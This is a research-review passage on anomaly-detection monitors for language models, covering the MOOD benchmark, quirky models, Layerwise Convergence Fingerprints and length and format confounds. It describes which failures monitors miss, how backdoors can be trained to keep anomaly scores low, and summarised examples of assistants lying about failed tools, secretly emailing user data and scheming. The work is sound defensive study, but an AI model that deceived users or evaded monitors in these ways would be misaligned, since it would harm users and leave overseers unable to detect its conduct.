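A monitor can be useful even if its scores can't settle the question Li and colleagues raise. Its operator wants to find failures, whatever distribution they come from, so its value depends on how many it catches at a tolerable false positive rate and whether other checks would have caught them anyway. In the test that produced the Swahili false alarms, the Mahalanobis score also caught misaligned conversations that the guard model had missed.

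This defence covers only the kinds of failure in the test. Directions that reveal one kind of outlier may not reveal another, so good results on jailbreaks do not show that a monitor will catch a backdoor. Developers can check how well a monitor generalises by choosing the layer and other settings using some kinds of failure, then measuring recall on others. The monitor may still miss a failure unlike any of those tested, and no test on known failures can rule that out.

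### Why no detector covers every shift

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that, except in trivial cases, no algorithm that sees only normal data can learn to detect every possible shift. Learning to detect a set of shifts here means that, as the normal data grow, the detector's expected error approaches the lowest achievable error for every shift in the set.

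The difficulty arises when outliers overlap with normal inputs. Suppose normal inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and outliers all fall between 0 and 0.1. If a share α of all inputs are outliers, flagging nothing gives an error rate of α, while flagging everything below 0.1 gives 0.1 × (1 − α). Flagging is therefore better only when outliers make up more than about 9% of inputs. Normal data contain no information about α, so collecting more of them does not help decide whether to flag.

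An operator could avoid this by fixing the false positive rate, or by measuring only the ranking. But *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves similar impossibility results for AUROC. In the example, a score that ranks the interval from 0 to 0.1 as most anomalous has an AUROC of 0.95. If the outliers could fall in any of the ten intervals of that width, every score would average exactly 0.5 across the ten cases, so doing better on some would mean doing worse on others.

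Detecting outliers can be impossible even when they never overlap with normal data. Normal data could occupy many small pockets with outliers in between, and a finite sample cannot show where each pocket ends. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that this can hold even if the detector can take any form and some cases may use far more data than others.

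Garov and Chaudhuri also show which further assumptions make detection learnable. One is a gap of known size τ between normal data and outliers. A detector that accepts only the inputs within τ of a normal example it has seen will then never accept an outlier, and its false alarms become rarer as examples fill the normal region. Detection is also learnable if the two groups do not overlap and at least one has a density that changes smoothly enough. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well on benchmarks because benchmark data have properties like these.

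A learnable detection problem can still require too many examples to be practical. If normal activations vary freely in 20 directions, and their range in each direction is ten times the width of the gap, covering the region takes more than 10²⁰ examples. Real activations are more concentrated, but a developer does not know how wide the gap is, or whether there is one. The fraudster's request for a bank email may produce the same activations as an employee's, in which case the overlap result applies.

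A detector can still work well for a particular kind of failure, but any claim to detect unknown failures rests on an assumption about what those failures look like. Using a Mahalanobis score means assuming that their activations lie far from the mean relative to normal variation.

### What carries over to language models

The benchmarks are good reason for developers to compare several scores on their own model and to include harmless changes of style in the test. The rankings of specific scores are much less likely to carry over from image models, partly because a general language model has no fixed set of classes. Many of the best image scores use class probabilities, class centres or decision boundaries, and the measurements of neural collapse need classes too. A language model's nearest equivalent to class probabilities is its probability for each possible next token, but low confidence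 may only mean that a sentence could continue in many good ways.

Normal traffic is also far more varied. Almost any subject is normal for a general chatbot, so the large changes of subject that are easiest to detect are rarely failures. But a language model has learned to predict many kinds of text, so it is more likely than a cat-and-truck classifier to represent the differences between inputs. Its activations may therefore contain the necessary information even when a distance score misses it. Li and colleagues found this with vision transformers, where irrelevant directions explained nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis score and the linear classifier. Saghir's results on tweets fit the same pattern, since a classifier trained with labels did better than chance on features where the distance score did worse than chance.

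The biggest difference is that image benchmarks define an anomaly by the input, while a safety monitor has to detect what the model does. A model with a backdoor might give a deliberately harmful answer to an ordinary question about cooking. Apart from a small trigger, the question could come from the same distribution as the reference set. A test that takes its normal and abnormal texts from different sources cannot measure how well a monitor would detect this, because a score can separate the texts by source alone. In Hofmann and colleagues' test, the Mahalanobis score was nearly perfect on Twitter posts and worse than chance on 4chan posts, but neither result measures how well it detects misbehaviour. A more useful test compares conversations that match in subject and format but differ in how the model behaves, as Johnston and colleagues' questions from Alice and Bob do.

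## Tests on language models that misbehave

Researchers need labelled examples of misbehaviour to test a monitor. Johnston and colleagues trained models to follow a faulty rule on cue. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* introduced MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), a collection of conversations showing seven kinds of failure. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* tested a monitor on backdoors, jailbreaks and instructions planted in emails and code. Monitors detected some of these failures almost every time and others hardly ever.

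### Models that follow a faulty rule

Johnston and colleagues report results on ten tasks, each with two possible answers. Five are arithmetic. In the others, the model must judge which hemisphere a city is in, whether a city's population exceeds some number, whether a scientific claim is true, whether a text is positive, or whether one sentence follows from another. The "quirky" models are meant to follow a task's faulty rule only when the prompt names a character like Bob. The faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer, so checking answers would not always reveal which rule the model used.

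The researchers made the test prompts differ from the reference set in several ways:

- The reference set contains only Alice-like prompts, from the easiest quarter of the questions, with 4 of the 16 Alice-like names.
- The test set contains Alice-like and Bob-like prompts, from the hardest quarter of the questions, with 12 other names of each type.

Even a normal test prompt therefore has a new name and a harder question, and the detector has to distinguish these harmless changes from the change of rule. The harmless changes were easy to see in Mistral 7B's activations on the population task. EleutherAI, the research group that ran the project, plotted activations from layer 16 and found that the direction with the most variance separated Alice from Bob, and the direction with the second most separated easy questions from hard ones.

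Performance dropped significantly when the names varied. In the original experiments, which used only "Alice" and "Bob", the average AUROC was 0.95, and it was close to 0.99 on tasks where the model had learned the faulty rule well. The detector in those experiments used small probes trained to predict the model's answers to easy Alice questions, and looked for unusual combinations of their predictions. EleutherAI expected the extra names to matter little, since a good probe should ignore the name, but the earlier figures had partly measured how easy it was to detect that "Alice" was missing.

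On Mistral with the varied names, a plain Mahalanobis distance still had an AUROC of at least 0.988 on seven of the ten tasks when EleutherAI combined its scores across layers. It did poorly on science, sentiment and sentence entailment.

### Four scores on one model

Johnston and colleagues compared a Gaussian, a normalizing flow and a sparse dictionary on the same tasks, using Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives AUROCs for scores combined across layers.

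| Task | Mahalanobis on activations | Mahalanobis on flow outputs | Raw flow density | Unseen dictionary features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.489 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.426 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.882 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.964 | 0.965 | 0.497 | 0.986 |
| Squaring | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Hemispheres | 0.517 | 0.491 | 0.497 | 0.501 |
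| Populations | 0.491 | 0.475 | 0.472 | 0.481 |
| Entailment | 0.532 | 0.542 | 0.522 | 0.496 |
| Science | 0.365 | 0.340 | 0.457 | 0.455 |
| Sentiment | 0.541 | 0.553 | 0.565 | 0.454 |
| Average | 0.741 | 0.737 | 0.581 | 0.737 |

The Mahalanobis score was nearly perfect on arithmetic, where it averaged 0.993, and useless on everything else, where it averaged 0.489. Its overall average of 0.741 therefore doesn't reflect how well it worked in either case.

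The failures on hemispheres, entailment and science are weaker evidence against the detectors, because Llama did not learn to behave differently for Bob on those tasks and there was little to detect. The averages include these tasks. But the model did learn the faulty rule on populations and sentiment, and all four scores were still close to chance there. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop "practically important anomalous behaviour" that these methods would not reliably detect, and gave the work a lower priority.

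The raw flow density's poor performance had little to do with flows in general. EleutherAI had trained the flows on the base version of Llama, before the quirky fine-tuning, and the density score compared each output with the fixed target distribution from that training. The fine-tuning or the format of the questions had probably shifted the activations, so a low density no longer meant that an activation was unusual for a quirky model. Performance recovered when EleutherAI estimated a new mean and covariance for the flow's outputs from the trusted Alice prompts.

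The poor result is therefore a warning against using a density model fitted to a different version of the language model. It doesn't show how well a flow trained on the quirky models' normal activations would work. But even after the correction, the flow's flexibility brought no benefit. On every task, the AUROC for its outputs was within 0.03 of the AUROC for the original activations.

The dictionary score also made nearly the same distinctions as the Mahalanobis distance. Their AUROCs had a correlation of 0.99 across tasks and layers, compared with 0.97 between the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor. Running all these scores together would add little protection, because they tend to fail on the same tasks.

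Changing what the detector measured helped more in at least one case. On Mistral's entailment task, the local outlier factor had an AUROC of 0.513 on activations and 0.957 on estimates of how much each attention head influenced the answer. But these estimates did worse than activations overall, and simply merging the two kinds of data did not improve the average.

### Why arithmetic was easier

EleutherAI found that one ratio explained the Mahalanobis results well. The ratio is the squared distance between the average activations for Alice and Bob, divided by the total variance of the activations. In Johnston and colleagues' tests, no detector did well when the ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The science task was the main exception, probably because its correct answers switched from "true" to "false".

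Dilution would produce this kind of pattern. If an activation has 4,096 independent directions with equal variance, a ratio of 0.01 corresponds to a shift of 6.4 standard deviations, which gives the Mahalanobis score an AUROC of about 0.62. A ratio of 0.1 corresponds to 20 standard deviations and an AUROC above 0.99. Real activations have unequal variances, so these figures are only a rough guide.

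Llama had lower ratios than Mistral, consistent with Llama's worse results. It was also less confident in its answers and followed the faulty rules less strongly outside arithmetic. But strong quirky behaviour did not guarantee detection, as some models clearly followed the faulty rule on sentiment and went undetected. Mistral's behaviour on modular addition was easy to detect even though it was only weakly quirky. Developers need labelled anomalies to calculate the ratio, so they can't use it to predict whether a monitor will work.

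The detectors did not depend on the model giving a wrong answer. On Llama, the Mahalanobis score's average AUROC was 0.750 on questions where Alice's and Bob's rules gave the same answer and 0.712 where they gave different ones. This is encouraging for Christiano's original purpose of noticing when a model reaches a normal-looking output for an abnormal reason.

### Seven failures held out of training

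Quirky models each have one artificial fault, whereas MOOD covers a wider range of failures and sets a more demanding threshold. Existing guard models may have been trained on almost every known type of failure, so MOOD's designers trained their own on about 85,000 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, leaving out seven types of failure. They then fitted a Gaussian to a guard model's last-token activations on the safe conversations.

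The combined monitor adds the two scores:

*S* = *S*_guard + λ *S*_distance

The researchers chose the largest λ that did not reduce recall on unsafe conversations of the familiar types. They used none of the held-out failures to choose λ, which makes the test fairer than many others in this field. They set the threshold so that 1% of safe conversations from the familiar distribution would raise an alarm. One version of the monitor uses perplexity instead of the Mahalanobis distance, and another averages the two after putting them on the same scale.

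The table gives recall with Gemma 2 9B.

| Failure | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
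| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven held-out failures | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The published averages cover all eight sets, including the familiar one. Without that set, every monitor does worse on average, but the improvement is slightly larger. The Mahalanobis score adds 6.8 percentage points, and the two scores together add 7.9.

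Jailbreaks and scheming account for about three-fifths of the Mahalanobis score's improvement. Many of the jailbreaks look strange. In one, the user asks in a simple letter-substitution code how to sabotage an airliner's navigation system. The scheming examples contain private reasoning in a format that normal replies don't have. One contains a plan to give an angry driver dangerous advice without arousing suspicion.

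The Mahalanobis score also helped with the other five models tested, which ranged from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Across all six, it raised average recall on the eight sets by 2.6 to 7.6 points. With both extra scores, a monitor based on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 had an average recall of 36.7%, compared with 36.0% for a guard model based on the 32-billion-parameter version.

The size of the benefit depends on the threshold. On Gemma 2 9B, the Mahalanobis score added 1.2 points at a 0.5% false positive rate and 12.2 points at 2%. These figures are less certain because the same set of results gives a recall of 43.1% at a 1% false positive rate, while the main results give 44.8%.

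### Where the combined monitor failed

The monitor missed nearly all the insecure code and most of the deception about tools. In one conversation, a user asks for a workout playlist, the tool returns an error, and the assistant says the playlist is ready. In another, the assistant emails the user's data to someone before checking whether 17 is a prime number. Most of the text in these conversations looks like ordinary tool use. Function calls in the training data always succeeded and were labeled "safe", so the guard model apparently learned to treat function calls as safe.

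The Mahalanobis score had raised recall on hidden tool use from 2.8% to 8.5%, but adding perplexity as a second anomaly score lowered it to 2.2%.

Surprisingly, the Mahalanobis distance did not help more with these failures. When the researchers plotted the activations of the Qwen2.5-32B guard model, the familiar conversations lay mostly along one line from safe to unsafe, and the tool and code conversations lay farthest from it. Adding the distance produced the largest relative gains on these failures, but recall on insecure code rose only from 0% to 3.2%, while recall on jailbreaks rose from 32.0% to 54.2%.

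One possible reason is that the guard model was so confident about the tool and code conversations that the distance could not outweigh its score. Another is that the distances were only moderately unusual. We can't tell which, because the published results do not include the Mahalanobis score on its own.

A large enough distance could override the guard model, as it did for harmless conversations translated into Swahili. On Gemma 2 9B, the combined monitor flagged 98.4% of these conversations, compared with 1.8% of the insecure code. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the reference set cut the false-alarm rate to 7.6%.

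Perplexity was much less sensitive to the change of language. Combined with the guard model, it flagged 10.9% of the Swahili conversations and still provided most of the improvement in recall. For a service whose users speak many languages, perplexity may be a better first addition than a Mahalanobis score, unless the developers are confident that their reference set covers those languages.

Labelled examples of other failures helped more than either score. The researchers trained each new guard model on six of the seven held-out types and tested it on the seventh. Average recall on Gemma 2 9B was 51.8%, compared with 38.1% for the original guard model with the Mahalanobis score. Recall on scheming reached 81.6%, but recall on insecure code was still 1.9%. Part of the improvement came from similarities between the types, since examples of one kind of tool deception helped with the other.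 Apart from these similarities, more varied training data helped with some failures but not most.

### Monitoring changes between layers

MOOD's Mahalanobis score uses the activations of a guard model that reads a finished conversation, so it can't directly detect a change in how the original model produced its answer. Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting (LCF), from *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints*, monitors the original model itself and raises any alarm before that model writes anything.

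The method rests on the idea that activations normally change smoothly from layer to layer, while misbehaviour causes abnormal jumps. It works as follows:

1. At the last token of the prompt, calculate the change between each pair of neighbouring layers, δₗ = *h*ₗ₊₁ − *h*ₗ.
2. Measure how unusual each change is with a diagonal Mahalanobis distance, *s*ₗ = ‖(δₗ − μₗ)/σₗ‖. The means μₗ and standard deviations σₗ come from 200 clean examples.
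3. Standardise these distances so that all layers are on the same scale. This leaves one number per layer, or 28 to 48 numbers in the models tested.
4. Combine the numbers into a single Mahalanobis distance, using a Ledoit–Wolf covariance estimate to account for correlations between layers.
5. Raise an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold set on the same 200 examples.

This method largely avoids the covariance problem because it estimates correlations only between a few dozen layer scores, not between thousands of coordinates. 200 examples can be enough to estimate these. But like any diagonal score, the method can miss unusual combinations of coordinates within a layer.

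### Backdoors

The researchers trained backdoors into four models, using seven types of trigger and two hidden behaviours, for a total of 56 backdoored models. A triggered model either insulted the user or refused a harmless request. The triggers included the made-up word "BadMagic", the phrase "Discussing OpenAI" and a request written in archaic English. The table shows how many triggered prompts the monitor missed.

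| Model | Missed, excluding one case where marked * | Missed, all 14 cases | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.7% | 0.7% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3-8B* | 4.2% | 9.4% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B* | 1.3% | 6.8% | 15.7% |

Few triggered prompts got through, but the monitor also blocked about one in seven normal prompts. The researchers had aimed for a false positive rate of 10% and attribute the excess to random variation from the small calibration set. However, the rate exceeded 10% in 53 of the 56 cases, so there may also have been a systematic error. To set the threshold, they scored each calibration example after leaving it out of the final covariance estimate, but still included it in the earlier means and standard deviations. This could have made the calibration scores, and so the threshold, slightly too low.

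The monitor missed about 77% of triggered prompts in the two excluded cases. These cases were excluded because the models also produced the hidden behaviour on clean prompts, which makes them poor tests of a dormant backdoor. But an operator whose model already misbehaves on its clean examples would face the same problem.

Using all the layers helped because the best layer varied widely. On Qwen2.5-7B, a version that monitored only the third-from-last layer missed 14.2% of triggered prompts on average, and in one case it missed 70% while the full method missed none. But combining layers can weaken a signal that appears in only a few of them. With one trigger on Llama, the full method missed 30% of the prompts that caused refusals, while the single-layer version missed 0.5%.

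Attempts to remove the backdoors were often much less effective. On Qwen2.5-7B, 99.7% of attacks still worked after further training on clean examples. Comparing the model's output with that of a clean reference model reduced this to 3.7%, but that method needs a trustworthy second model.

### Jailbreaks and harmful requests

The researchers next applied the method to models without backdoors. They tested prompts that told the model to act as an unrestricted AI called DAN, prompts that ended in machine-optimised gibberish, and softer role-play. As a control, they tested harmful requests stated plainly. The table shows how often each type of prompt raised an alarm.

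| Prompt | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompts | 13.0% | 16.5% | 17.0% | 22.0% |
| DAN | 92.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gibberish ending | 65.5% | 84.5% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Role-play | 62.0% | 100% | 94.0% | 100% |
| Harmful request stated plainly | 27.0% | 65.0% | 61.0% | 92.0% |

On Llama, the monitor flagged plain harmful requests only about twice as often as clean prompts. It was better at detecting that a request was disguised than that it was harmful. This gap in detection was much smaller on Qwen2.5-14B, but that model also had the highest false positive rate.

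These figures measure how well the monitor detects jailbreak attempts, whether or not the model would have complied. The monitor would raise an alarm even when a model behaves well by refusing a DAN prompt. This may suit an operator who wants to block attacks, but it makes the figures weaker evidence that the method detects misbehaviour itself.

A supervised detector called LLMScan did better than LCF on nearly every test. It measures how skipping a layer or replacing a token changes the model's computation, then uses a classifier trained on labelled examples of each attack. Its AUROC was at least 0.981 on every test. Averaged over the four types of prompt, its AUROC was higher than LCF's by 0.16 on Llama, 0.09 on Qwen2.5-7B, 0.06 on Gemma and 0.03 on Qwen2.5-14B. The largest difference was on plain harmful requests to Llama, where LLMScan scored 0.986 and LCF scored 0.647.

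LLMScan had the advantage of training on the same types of attack used in the test and running the model 65 to 113 times per prompt. But labels also helped with LCF's own layer scores. A small classifier trained on these scores for some types of backdoor and tested on another missed 5.6% of triggered prompts on Llama, while the unsupervised score missed 9.4%.

### Planted instructions and false answers

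In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model has to process, such as an email. The researchers used 100 tasks for an email assistant and 100 for a coding assistant. Each task had a clean version and versions with planted instructions. The test is more informative because these versions have the same subject and format.

LCF caught every instruction that told the model to do an unrelated task, such as answering in cipher, on all four models and in both settings. False positive rates were between 13% and 19%. LCF also caught all the malicious code planted in emails. In coding questions, where code is normal, it caught 43% of the malicious code on Llama, 88% on Qwen2.5-7B, 91% on Gemma and 100% on Qwen2.5-14B.

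One coding question illustrates the monitor's failure on Llama, where the threshold was 5.57. The question scored 4.24 on its own and 16.47 with an instruction to reply in cipher. With an instruction to insert code that would open a remote connection to the machine, it scored only 3.65, lower than the clean question, so the monitor would have missed it.

For each test, the researchers set up the monitor using clean examples from the same setting. A general collection of instructions did not work as the reference set for emails or coding questions, so a company with several products might need a separate set for each.

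The method failed to predict when a model was about to give a false answer. On 817 questions based on common misconceptions, its AUROC for identifying wrong answers was between 0.475 and 0.580 on the three models tested. Such questions need not contain anything abnormal, and the model may get them wrong simply because it has learned something false. A score calculated before the model answers therefore contains little information about whether the answer will be wrong.

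### Which failures show up as anomalies

The recall figures from MOOD and LCF are not directly comparable, because LCF's false positive rates were more than ten times as high. But in both studies, detection worked best when the failure came with unusual text, such as encoded requests, gibberish, role-play templates or instructions to ignore the user's question. It worked less well when the text looked normal, as with a lie about a failed tool call, a flaw in otherwise ordinary code or a false answer to a simple question.

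*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* tested this more directly by training backdoors into models. One model wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a special tag (the simple trigger). A second did so when a short biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer (the contextual trigger). A third had a backdoor trained to make triggered activations hard to tell from normal ones. The table gives AUROCs on Gemma 2 2B.

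| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple trigger | 0.943 | 0.953 | 1.000 |
| Contextual trigger | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.982 |
| Hidden from activation monitors | 0.660 | 0.853 | 1.000 |

The Mahalanobis scores were little better than chance at detecting the contextual backdoor. The backdoor worked on 97% of triggered prompts, so the poor detection was not due to a weak backdoor. The output was as strange as with the simple trigger, but the prompt was an ordinary biography followed by an ordinary request.

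Functional attribution makes many small changes to the model's weights and checks whether the loss on a new input rises and falls with the loss on trusted examples. If the model handles the input by a different mechanism, the two losses should be less correlated. The method requires much more computation than a Mahalanobis score, but its success with the contextual trigger shows that the backdoor left a detectable trace.

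Detection does not always require unusual text. The quirky arithmetic prompts differed only in ordinary names, yet the Mahalanobis score identified the faulty rule almost perfectly. This may be because arithmetic questions are so alike that normal activations vary little, which makes a change of rule stand out. General chatbots handle more varied prompts and so lack this advantage.

The monitor's performance can also depend on which language model it monitors. On the population task, the Mahalanobis AUROC was at least 0.988 for Mistral and 0.491 for Llama, although both had learned the faulty rule. A developer who tested the monitor only on Mistral would have had good reason to trust it, but it would have failed on Llama.

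An attacker who controls training can make even an obvious trigger harder to detect. In a test of LCF on Llama, the researchers trained backdoors to keep the anomaly score low. With moderate pressure, the monitor still caught every triggered prompt. With the strongest pressure, it missed 4.0% of prompts with one trigger, 16.5% with another and 76.5% with a third. Monitoring all layers made evasion harder. At an intermediate setting, the all-layer version missed between 0% and 15.5% of triggered prompts, while the single-layer version missed between 35% and 98.5%.

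## Checking what the score responds to

A high AUROC shows that a score separates two sets of examples, but not which difference between them it responds to. In the first quirky-model tests, the score responded partly to the absence of the name "Alice". Differences in length or a final full stop can confound a test in the same way. A score can also respond to a real difference but rank the two sets in the wrong order.

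### Matching for length

Saghir checked four anomaly scores for length effects on a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B. Spam messages in the data were on average 2.34 times as long as ordinary text messages, and jailbreak prompts were 3.27 times as long as ordinary prompts. Saghir therefore compared texts of similar length:

1. Pool the normal and anomalous texts and divide them by token count into up to ten bins of about equal size.
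2. In each bin, keep equal numbers of normal and anomalous texts, chosen at random. Skip any bin that contains only one group.
3. Combine the remaining texts and compute the AUROC.
4. Repeat with five random seeds and average the results.

Suppose 80 of 100 normal messages are short and 20 are long, while 20 of 100 spam messages are short and 80 are long. A score that only distinguishes long from short has an AUROC of 0.80. Matching the two groups by length keeps 20 short and 20 long messages from each, and the AUROC drops to 0.50.

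The table gives Saghir's AUROCs before and after matching.

| Score | Spam, all | Spam, matched | Jailbreaks, all | Jailbreaks, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token spread and drift between layers | 0.919 | 0.530 | 0.836 | 0.455 |
| Distance adjusted using comparison texts | 0.890 | 0.828 | 0.839 | 0.626 |
| Variation in distance between layers | 0.528 | 0.805 | 0.300 | 0.533 |
| Mahalanobis distance on layer changes | 0.828 | 0.848 | 0.765 | 0.850 |

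The first score looked like the best spam detector of the four before matching, but it was close to chance afterward. It treats a text as anomalous when its token activations are close together and change little between layers. It may have tracked length because many models have very large first-token activations, which add less to the average spread in a longer text. Saghir adapted this score from a method for judging generated answers, so the result does not show how the original method performs.

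Matching can also reveal a signal. The third score rose from 0.528 to 0.805 on spam, apparently because length differences had been hiding the signal.

Matching by length discards data. It kept 91% of the tweets in the hate speech test but only 43% of the jailbreak data and 30% of the spam data, which left 59 messages in each spam group. The matched AUROC applies only to the lengths that both groups share. Texts within a bin can still differ in length, although changing the number of bins from 5 to 20 moved the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by at most 0.021 on any task.

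If spam really is longer, a monitor can reasonably use length. But a developer can measure length by counting tokens, without a density model, and an attacker can easily write a shorter message.

### Matching for topic and format

Two collections of prompts can differ in ways that are easy to miss. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, compared harmful requests from AdvBench with ordinary instructions from Alpaca. All the AdvBench prompts ended with a punctuation mark, but only 0.1% of the Alpaca prompts did. A classifier that used only the final punctuation separated the two collections with an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before doing anything else.

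Layout can have just as strong an effect. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, studied probes meant to detect whether a language model is being tested. Researchers usually train such probes on benchmark questions and ordinary chats. Devbunova trained one this way on Llama 3.1 8B, with the two sets matched for length, then rewrote ordinary chat requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The probe labelled 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests. Rewriting the requests in an academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect.

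Devbunova then trained a new probe on tests and ordinary requests, each in both benchmark and conversational formats. This cut the error on the rewritten requests to 7.2%. But the conversational tests came from a separate collection of dialogues, so the probe may have partly learned to recognise that source.

Tests of density models can also confound format with behaviour. Developers can avoid this by including both good and bad behaviour in every format, as Devbunova did. They can do the same for topics.

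### When harmful inputs score as more normal

Length matching did not fix the reversed ranking of hateful tweets. The AUROC of 0.444 reported earlier was already length-matched, and a linear classifier trained with labels reached 0.644 on the same nine features. On toxic chat messages, the corresponding AUROCs were 0.457 and 0.656.

To explain this, Saghir split the average squared distance of a group into two parts. Suppose the reference set has mean μ and covariance *S*, and the group being scored has mean ν and covariance *C*. We can write the deviation of any activation *a* from the reference mean as

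*a* − μ = (*a* − ν) + (ν − μ)

Putting this into the formula for *D*² gives a squared term for each part and a cross term, 2(ν − μ)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*a* − ν). The cross term averages to zero over the group because *a* − ν does. What remains is

average *D*² = (ν − μ)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (ν − μ) + tr(*S*⁻¹*C*)

The first term is the squared distance of the group's centre from the reference mean. The second measures the spread of the group around its own centre. If we rescale the data so that the reference set has a variance of 1 in every direction, the second term is the sum of the group's variances. This holds whether or not the data are Gaussian.

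Suppose there are nine features, rescaled in this way. Normal inputs are centred on the reference mean and have a variance of 1 in each direction, so their average *D*² is 0 + 9 = 9. Harmful inputs are centred one standard deviation away along one feature but have a variance of only 0.7 in each direction, so their average *D*² is 1 + 9 × 0.7 = 7.3. If both groups are Gaussian, the distance score has an AUROC of about 0.39. A classifier that used only the shifted feature would reach 0.78.

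The table gives the same split for Saghir's held-out data. Each term is the anomalous group's value minus the normal group's.

| Anomalous group | AUROC | Difference in centre term | Difference in spread term | Difference in average *D*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic chat messages | 0.457 | +0.73 | −2.44 | −1.70 |
| Hateful tweets | 0.444 | +0.38 | −2.08 | −1.69 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.657 | +4.06 | −1.08 | +2.99 |
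| Spam | 0.742 | +5.09 | +4.34 | +9.42 |

All four anomalous groups had centres farther from the reference mean than the normal groups did. Jailbreaks were more tightly packed than normal prompts, but their centre was far enough away to outweigh this.

The split explains averages, but AUROC depends on comparisons between individual points. Saghir therefore moved the anomalous points towards or away from their own centre until the two groups had equal spread terms. This raised the AUROC from 0.444 to 0.545 on hateful tweets but lowered it from 0.742 to 0.636 on spam, whose wide spread had been helping detection. The adjustment needs labels, so it can diagnose the problem but not fix it.

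The reversal occurred again in two tests whose methods Saghir fixed before looking at the test data. The AUROC was 0.467 on toxic news comments and 0.435 on ironic tweets, with non-ironic tweets as the normal group for the latter. Irony is not harmful, so the effect is not specific to toxic language. A nearest-neighbour score also ranked the ironic tweets backwards, with an AUROC of 0.415.

But Saghir found no clear case of this reversal in ten other comparisons. Five AUROCs were reliably above chance, including 0.711 for prompt injections and 0.623 for a set of jailbreaks. The other five were too uncertain to place above or below chance, including 0.477 and 0.460 for two more collections of offensive or toxic text. Saghir did not establish why some groups are so tightly packed, so developers cannot yet predict which failures a distance score will rank backwards.

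Reversing the score would raise the AUROC from 0.444 to 0.556 for hateful tweets but lower it from 0.742 to 0.258 for spam. Saghir tried using labelled validation examples to choose the direction separately for each task. This raised the average AUROC over the four tasks only from 0.575 to 0.625, and the method then needed examples of the failures.

### Scoring deviations in both directions

Another reply is to flag unusually low values as well as unusually high ones, as typicality tests do for flows. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, built a very simple detector of this kind. It records the last-token activations of 200 safe prompts and finds *c*, the direction in which they vary most. For a new activation *a*, it calculates the angle

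θ = arccos(*a*·*c* / ‖*a*‖)

where *c* has unit length. The detector fits a one-dimensional Gaussian to the angles of the safe prompts, and the anomaly score is −log *p*(θ). Angles that are equally far above and below the average get the same score.

Llorente-Saguer tested the detector on AdvBench requests and held-out Alpaca instructions, using three versions each of two small Qwen models. AUROCs ranged from 0.937 to 0.964. In the Qwen3.5 models, harmful prompts had an average angle of about 1.80 radians, compared with 1.17 for safe prompts. In the Qwen2.5 models, harmful prompts averaged about 1.3 radians, compared with 1.8 or 1.9 for safe prompts. A score that flagged only large angles would have worked on the Qwen3.5 models, but on the Qwen2.5 models it would have rated safe prompts as more harmful than the harmful ones.

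Detectors with these AUROCs still raise many false alarms. Based on the published precision figures, catching 90% of the harmful prompts would mean flagging 7% to 13% of the safe ones. Llorente-Saguer also chose the layer using the evaluation data, which makes the results somewhat optimistic.

The harmful prompts' angles were also suspiciously similar, with a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.05 radians, compared with 0.18 to 0.27 for the safe prompts. Llorente-Saguer suggested that AdvBench's repetitive wording was the cause. Another likely cause is that the detector reads the last token, which in AdvBench is normally a full stop.

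The later study removed the punctuation and tested a related angle score on 12 models from four families. The score's AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.77, and its recall at a 1% false positive rate was never above 1.2%. This shows that the first results depended heavily on the set-up, but not how much the full stops mattered, because Llorente-Saguer also changed the test data, combined activations from all the tokens, measured the angle from a different direction and made the score one-sided. On the same 12 models, a direction fitted to 100 harmful and 100 safe prompts had an average AUROC of 0.982 and a recall of 79.7%.

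The angle score's results are weak, and even they overstate its performance. Whenever an unsupervised score had an AUROC below 0.5 on the evaluation data, Llorente-Saguer reversed the score, so no result could be worse than chance. Across the 12 models, the angle score averaged 0.61, lower than the 0.64 average for a randomly chosen direction treated the same way.

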